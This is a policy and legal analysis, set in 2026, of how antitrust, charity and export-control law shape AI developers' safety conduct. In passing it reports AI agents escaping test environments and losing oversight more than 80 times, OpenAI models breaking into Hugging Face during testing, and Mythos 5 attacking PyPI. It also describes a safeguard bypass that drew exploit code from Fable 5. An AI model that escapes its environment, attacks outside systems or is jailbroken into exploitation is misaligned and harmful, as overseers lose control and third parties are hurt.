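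A company can face antitrust action for publicly inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2006 the FTC obtained a consent order against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two companies could end a price war. The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which can cover an attempt to collude. Amodei's proposal was much less specific, and he said openly that it needed the government's support, so a similar case against Anthropic seems unlikely.

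There is also little sign that the companies have slowed down together. METR's November study found that Anthropic had sped up. The subscribers could point to the halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had enough reason to halt it independently. The suit looks weak on the public evidence, but private messages in which the companies set limits for one another would make it much stronger.

### How courts judge an agreement

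If the subscribers prove an agreement, the judge has to decide how to assess it. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and the plaintiff does not have to show that such an agreement harmed the market.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

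A promise to release fewer or weaker models resembles a restriction on output. The closest American precedent dates from 1969, when the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on air pollution to delay pollution-control equipment, so that no company would install a device before the others were ready. The defendants settled without a trial, so no court decided whether to condemn the agreement outright. The case is a warning to both sides of the AI debate that prosecutors can treat slower innovation as a harm in itself, and that an industry can use cooperation on a public danger to avoid dealing with it.

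### Sharing incident reports

Courts generally apply the rule of reason when competitors exchange information, unless the exchange is part of a more serious violation, such as price fixing. A report on how a model escaped its test environment can help other developers close the same gap without mentioning prices, customers or launch dates. The legal risk is low if developers omit those details and send the report only to security staff.

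The risk grows if the report describes an unreleased model's abilities and planned release date, because a rival could use these details to adjust its own schedule. A neutral organisation could remove them before passing the report on. Developers can also avoid the problem by publishing, since OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face was enough to prompt Anthropic's review.

### Agreeing on test standards

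Common tests can help competition by letting customers compare models, so courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. The main danger is that established companies will design a standard to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited more than 200 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the leading steel conduit manufacturer was not immune from the antitrust claim.

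An agreement among developers to run the same hacking test and publish the results would therefore be fairly safe, particularly if smaller companies and outside experts helped design the test. A test that only the four defendants could afford would be easier to challenge. A rule that no member may release a model that fails would also be easier to challenge, because the members would be jointly deciding which models reach the market. They could reduce the legal risk by letting each company decide how to respond to a failure, but this would make the standard less protective.

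### Agreeing to delay training or release

Suppose three developers each plan to release a new model in March, but agree to wait until September so that outside evaluators can examine all three models. A judge might condemn this outright as a restriction on output. A more cautious judge might apply the rule of reason, since courts have little experience of joint safety pauses. Even then, the subscribers could argue that the agreement made them wait six months for a better product. An agreement to delay a large training run would affect the market less directly, but would have a similar effect if it delayed the resulting model.

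The damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If the three companies had ten million subscribers between them, and the delay made each subscription worth $2 a month less for six months, the loss would be $120 million. Antitrust law triples that to $360 million. Each company would be liable for the full amount, and one that paid more than its share could not make the others reimburse it.

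The same six-month delay would be legal if each developer read the evaluators' findings and independently decided to wait, because the legal objection is to the developers' agreement. But developers that fear being overtaken are the ones that most need an agreement, because without one they cannot be confident that their rivals will wait.

### Why a safety benefit may not be a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had chosen competition, so defendants may argue that a restraint promotes competition but not that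 competition itself is harmful.

Developers would defend a joint pause with nearly the same argument, saying that competition leads them to release models before they are ready. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the engineers' case for the view that the law arguably forbids weighing lost competition against other benefits. The expert adds that antitrust agencies have no expertise in such comparisons and that accepting safety as a justification could lead to demands to accept many other social goals.

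Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that antitrust policy can accommodate more cooperation between developers without giving up the core principles of competition. One possible legal argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. Businesses may be reluctant to buy AI agents if they cannot tell which ones are safe, so a common minimum standard could increase demand and give developers more customers to compete for. A federal appeals court took a broad view of such benefits in 1993, when it ordered a trial judge to consider whether an agreement among elite universities on financial aid had widened students' choices.

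The quality argument is strongest when the danger is to the customer. It is much weaker for a break-in at a company that bought nothing from the developer, or for a catastrophe that mostly harms the public, because the benefits of preventing these harms fall outside the market in which the companies compete. A joint pause to prevent such a catastrophe is therefore hard to defend under current law, however large the danger.

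*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state could also exempt such an agreement from federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that dates from 1943, that law does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. In California, for instance, officials would have to review the limits developers agreed on and have the power to reject them. This would require technical expertise, but it would also give the public some control over the agreement.

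### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government did not have to take part in talks between developers but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. They can both be right, because a developer can give evaluators access, improve its security and publish incident reports without anyone's permission, but takes a serious legal risk if it agrees with rivals to limit progress.

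The companies' requests seem to have become more ambitious. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

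The suspicion is reasonable, but a slowdown would not automatically protect the leading companies. If it applied only to them, smaller and foreign rivals could catch up. It would protect the leaders from competition if they also set standards that newcomers could not afford to meet, or persuaded the government to impose such standards on everyone. An antitrust exemption could guard against this by excluding any agreement that binds other companies.

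The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, would protect information-sharing, mutual assistance and coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The people who wrote that article had developed an earlier version of the proposal. The bill covers specified dangers, including biological and cyber weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, theft by hostile states, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI.

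Under the bill, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address one of those dangers. They would also have to limit other uses of information they received and notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was reasonably likely to increase the danger. These conditions address much of the objection to a blanket exemption, although a company may find it hard to prove that it acted "exclusively" to address a danger when a delay also saves it money.

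Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks are two of the bill's sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, concentrates on legislation and on measures that Anthropic can take alone. Neither creates the same antitrust problem, because neither requires developers to agree with one another.

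Most of the experts who answered the Chamber, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many of them welcomed guidance from enforcers. One warned that industries have a long history of adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

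### What enforcers have offered

Developers have less official guidance than they had a few years ago. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024 without a replacement, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about. The agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, according to the technology trade association NetChoice (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked them to address AI safety directly, and the Mercatus Center wanted guidance on safety testing. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published them by early December.

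Companies can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, or the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security objects that these responses often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered security risk. But the agencies can choose to move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 collaborations within a week of receiving the necessary information. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

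Guidance would not prevent suits like the subscribers', because a federal agency's enforcement policy does not bind private plaintiffs. Cybersecurity offers a precedent, since the two agencies stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about threats. Congress still passed a law the next year to exempt such sharing, partly because companies remained uncertain about their liability.

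### Whether antitrust fears have stopped cooperation

The clearest evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, and the copied models may lack the original's safeguards. Meserole said that forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He added that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

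Meserole's testimony is unusually direct evidence of legal influence, since the head of the organisation attributed a specific decision to antitrust law. However, the forum's members would benefit from looser antitrust rules, and stopping distillation protects their revenue as well as the public. The testimony shows that antitrust fears limited cooperation on security, but not that they prevented a joint pause or made a particular model more dangerous.

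The evidence that antitrust concerns limit joint testing is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may discourage joint work on unreleased systems. But the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor, and antitrust concerns did not stop them from testing released ones. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns are why developers don't collaborate more. This is plausible, but the employees spoke off the record, so it cannot be checked.

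Competition alone is enough to explain why developers have not paused. According to an analysis in Lawfare, no developer could be confident that the others would follow if it stopped. Removing the antitrust risk would let them negotiate, but they would still have to agree on what triggers a pause, when it ends, and how to detect cheating.

Antitrust law has therefore probably changed safety conduct, mostly by making developers more cautious about working together. The subscribers' suit may add to that caution even if it fails, because company lawyers can now cite an actual suit over a public call for a joint slowdown. Before September, lawyers could warn executives only that someone might sue.

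### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

Ordinary competition enforcement has had much less to do with safety. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The agency wanted to know whether large cloud companies were using these deals to gain influence over AI developers or disadvantage rivals.

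In a January 2025 report, FTC staff wrote that the cloud companies had obtained financial stakes in the developers, some consultation and control rights, and commitments to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' computing services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information. The report did not require any changes to the partnerships.

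The FTC had asked how the partnerships affected oversight of the developers and decisions about new products, both of which can matter for safety. But the staff used the answers to assess competition and did not examine whether an investor had pressed a developer to shorten its tests or release a model early.

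## Charity law: the conditions placed on OpenAI's restructuring

Because OpenAI began as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were able to set conditions on its 2025 restructuring. They made it promise that its directors would ignore investors' financial interests in decisions about safety and security, and they protected the powers of a committee that can stop a release. At most other developers, directors have to answer to investors for the cost of delaying a model.

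### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they don't, the people the charity is meant to help are usually too large and vague a group to sue, so the state attorney general acts for them. OpenAI has been a Delaware nonprofit since 2015, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's affairs, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

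California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a similar power under a state law on supervising charities. The law covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI explains.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of the restructuring. Jennings had already begun a review, for which she hired independent lawyers and an investment bank. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

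The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares. Its financial stake was only about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The attorneys general had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI needed to restructure quickly. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut its planned investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not finished by the end of 2025. A lawsuit from either state might have made OpenAI miss that deadline, even if the state eventually lost. Neither office had to show that a model was dangerous or that anyone had misled a customer.

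Former employees, charities and Elon Musk also opposed the original plan, so the two offices do not deserve all the credit. But OpenAI abandoned a public proposal and named the offices among its reasons, which is unusually good evidence that a general-purpose law changed how a developer governs itself.

### The safety conditions

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, on nearly the same conditions.

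The Safety and Security Committee consists of Foundation directors. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

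OpenAI gave the committee its authority in September 2024, more than a year before the agreement. The memorandum describes the power to halt releases as one the committee already had, and the attorneys general made the committee's powers harder to remove.

The company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, requires its directors to put the mission first. On safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh those interests too.

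Suppose the committee wants to delay a model for three months, which would cost OpenAI $6 billion in revenue. The rule forbids directors to weigh the shareholders' loss against the danger. But a director could argue that the delay would harm humanity by depriving OpenAI of money for safety research or by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The rule permits these arguments because they concern the mission, so directors still have a lot of freedom to accept the risk. Sam Altman made a related argument in court in 2026, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

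The attorneys general also obtained rights to information. Under the California memorandum, members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The company must also publish a progress report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026.

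The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these changes at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum does not specify how far in advance. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto in any of these cases, but the notice gives him time to ask a court to intervene.

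Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's published list of conditions expressly requires OpenAI to report safety incidents to the attorneys general. Kolter's right to information as chair is limited to what the company shares with its board, so if managers never tell the board about a warning from staff, they don't have to tell him either.

### How a state would enforce them

The California conditions are binding. They are set out in a signed memorandum that ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its promises, for instance to appoint a required director or hand over a contract. But the memorandum sets no fine for a breach.

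In Delaware, Jennings made the commitments a condition of not objecting, and she could ask the state's Court of Chancery to enforce the charity's purpose. The mission rule also binds the company's directors under ordinary corporate law because it is in the certificate of incorporation. The Foundation can remove company directors who ignore the rule, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be judging their own conduct.

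How easily a state could win depends on the condition:

| Condition | What the attorney general would have to show |
|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, within a year | Nobody held such a seat by the deadline |
| A contract giving the committee an approval right | OpenAI did not sign it, or acted without the required approval |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation, free of charge | The Foundation reasonably needed more than it received |
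| Only the mission counts on safety questions | Directors gave weight to investors' returns or another interest |

OpenAI met the first of these about six weeks early. On September 9, 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company's compliance. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

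The overlap between the two boards weakens the condition on resources. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement with the company about what the Foundation needs, but the boards are unlikely to disagree when most of their members are the same people. To prove a breach of the mission rule, a state would need minutes, messages or testimony about the directors' reasons. It would have little chance against directors who had recorded a plausible argument about the mission.

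Bonta also reserved all his rights, and his agreement not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could try to reopen the restructuring, but a judge would be reluctant to undo it because investors have since put $122 billion into the new company.

The promise of nonprofit control also has a loophole, since it lasts only as long as the Foundation holds its special shares, and the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. Bonta would probably receive 21 days' notice, because giving up the shares would normally be a change of control.

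### What the committee has done with its powers

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would restrain the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Some evidence comes from Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" (trial transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He also said that the committee's questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He added that the company had not resisted.

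The committee has therefore affected OpenAI's safety conduct, but the law's contribution is uncertain. The quoted testimony omits the models, the dates and the length of the delays. If the delays came before October 2025, the committee was using a power OpenAI had created voluntarily. If they came later, the attorneys general can claim part of the credit, because under OpenAI's original plan the nonprofit would have had no role in safety by then. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee asked for little.

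The Hugging Face break-in exposed a possible gap in these powers. OpenAI's models carried out the attack during an internal test, before there was any release to halt. The committee also oversees model development, and its approval right may cover a dangerous test. But Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions. By late June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee.

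After the break-in, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its review, according to Fortune (2026). Directors with other jobs need staff to do that well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That description leaves out the nonprofit's power to stop a release, but he was answering a question about safety research, so it does not prove that the Foundation neglects oversight.

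OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and the decision may have been made by its managers, the committee, or both. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their open letter partly to this committee, but the conditions do not require the committee to hear staff complaints or protect those who make them.

### California goes to court under other laws

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the Foundation and the company, making California the tenth state to sue OpenAI since June.

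The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on charity law. Both could apply to a developer that had never been a charity. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that the models had escaped.

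OpenAI admitted to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In its complaint, California alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

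If that is accurate, the information rights in the memorandum have not given Bonta what he needs. He could argue that 80 losses of control are information about OpenAI's "operations", which the company had promised to provide in time for their meetings, but a subpoena is a much clearer demand than that vague promise. Private contact between his office and OpenAI may have worked better. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

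There are good reasons to prefer the other laws. To win under the mission rule, Bonta would have to prove what directors were thinking, whereas the consumer claim depends on what OpenAI told people and what it did. A public nuisance claim does not require Hugging Face to have been OpenAI's customer. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total. Unless a judge counts every misled customer as a violation, the court order Bonta wants matters far more for safety than the penalties. Any penalty on the Foundation would also come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

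Delaware is not a party to the suit. Jennings had said at the time of the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024 to try to enforce its charitable purpose as a private citizen. According to Piedmont Exedra, he claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission under Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, to enrich insiders. He said he had supported having a for-profit arm, but not one that overshadowed the charity. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted damages, a reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

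Private people can rarely bring such a case. Under California law, the people who can sue over misuse of a charity's assets include the attorney general, the charity's directors and officers, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. Donors usually give up any say over a gift once the charity has it. Musk could not sue as a director because he had left the board in 2018. He argued instead that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose and that this created a trust he could enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, but few other people could make the same argument. Bonta's office had declined to join Musk's suit.

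At the trial in the spring of 2026, Musk's witnesses included a former safety employee, a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and an expert on nonprofit governance. But Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The legal question was whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and an unsafe test would have mattered only as evidence of that.

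In May the jury rejected Musk's suit, in which he had sought $150 billion (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict does not prevent either attorney general from enforcing the 2025 conditions, because neither was a party to the case.

OpenAI described the suit as an attempt by Musk, who owns xAI, to damage a competitor, and he did have a commercial motive. But without his suit, the public would probably not have heard Kolter and Taylor testify about the Foundation's role in safety. The documents that came out also described business between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders held shares. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, this business included a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, had personal stakes.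 Charity regulators have long experience with such conflicts of interest but very little experience judging whether a test environment is secure.

### Why other developers do not face this law

OpenAI's founders chose to start a charity, and its later leaders could not simply take the assets out of it. Google and Meta have always been ordinary businesses. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It has a public purpose, but its assets belong to a company with shareholders, not to a charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the OpenAI Foundation in that it elects most of the board, but Anthropic designed the trust itself and did not need an attorney general's approval. If Anthropic's directors put profit ahead of safety, Jennings could not sue them on behalf of humanity.

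Even at OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most influence when the company needed them not to object. They might regain some of it if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do by 2027. A sale that transferred control or reduced the rights of the Foundation's special shares would require 21 days' notice, but OpenAI could probably avoid giving notice by leaving those shares as they are and selling ordinary ones. New developers can avoid charity law by not starting as charities, and OpenAI's long negotiation with two states gives founders a reason to choose another structure.

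## Export-control law: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In one evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which restricts transfers of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to cut off all users' access to Anthropic's two newest models. The department acted much faster than Delaware and California, which negotiated for months to place conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the order the most significant federal intervention in an AI company's operations until then.

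### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law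 firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" again. On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane, his letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

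### A new use of export law

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce usually publishes rules that apply to every exporter. It can also send a private letter to "inform" one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national.

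Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind this fear. He also relied on a power over emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

The order's legal basis was open to challenge. Claude's users send requests and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on a server. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover such remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching a law on technology transfers to cover the mere use of a model.

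Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It does not appear to have sued, so no court has decided whether the order was lawful. A lawsuit would have been unattractive. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would also have had to keep the models offline during the case or risk prosecution. Anthropic was preparing to go public, which Semafor pointed out would be hard with a key product off the market.

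### How serious the flaw was

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. An official who learned that they could be bypassed had good reason to worry about what else they might fail to block.

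Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit. Anthropic distinguished this narrow bypass from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour and which nobody had found for Fable 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, argued that withdrawing the models also hurt defenders who use them to find flaws in their own code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

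Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, and it ran the comparisons itself. But it named the rival models, so others could repeat the tests, and Commerce has published no evidence against its account. According to Anthropic, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

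On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about this flaw. The government's broader concern was still reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass.

### What Anthropic changed

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main model. It blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic regarded the behaviour in Amazon's report as ordinary defensive work, so without the order it would probably not have accepted this inconvenience to its customers so quickly. This is strong evidence that the order gave the government leverage over Anthropic, although the change prevented little harm if Anthropic was right about the behaviour.

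Anthropic's other promises could matter more. It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials about significant bypasses of safeguards and provide computing power for government tests. Some of this continues earlier cooperation. Anthropic also began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is.

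The export-control order affected other developers too. After a request from the administration, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A separate executive order of June 2 invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the arrangement, according to S&P Global (2026). Such a threat could get more unreleased models tested than the export-control order did.

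Still, export control is poorly matched to this danger because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify who was American, it could lawfully have kept Fable 5 open to all Americans, including criminals, while the bypass still worked. The order also shut out foreign employees who might have helped fix the bypass.

The order also did nothing about how Anthropic tested its models. Mythos 5's PyPI attack, which the company disclosed at the end of July, was worse than anything in Amazon's report, but there is no public sign that Commerce considered requiring a licence again.

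### Why the order was so fast

A company must obey an export order immediately and argue against it afterwards, whereas a plaintiff who wants to stop a company has to persuade a judge first. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would ignore an order even if their lawyers thought it invalid.

| Action | Who had to approve it | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
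| Commerce's order to Anthropic | Commerce officials | About 90 minutes |
| xAI's restraining order against a former engineer | A federal judge | Five days |
| Florida's request to halt OpenAI's new models | A state judge | No ruling after two months |
| New Mexico's penalties against Meta | A jury | More than two years |

Much of the time in the slower cases is spent on procedures that protect the defendant and inform the public. Anthropic had no hearing at which to show that rival models could do the same things. Commerce published no standard for how dangerous a bypass must be to trigger an order, so other developers could not tell whether their own models were at risk. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

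It is also unclear what technical review took place. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether he had judged all models by the same standard and whether he had followed the legal process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. Kessler later testified that a letter of this kind needed no review by other departments. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments, but he did not describe the findings.

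In a real emergency, holding a public consultation before the order would make no sense. If a bypass let anyone attack hospitals, 90 minutes might be too long. But the government could act first and explain soon afterwards. When a federal judge issues a restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit would have required Commerce to give reasons and hear Anthropic by June 26. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

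### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

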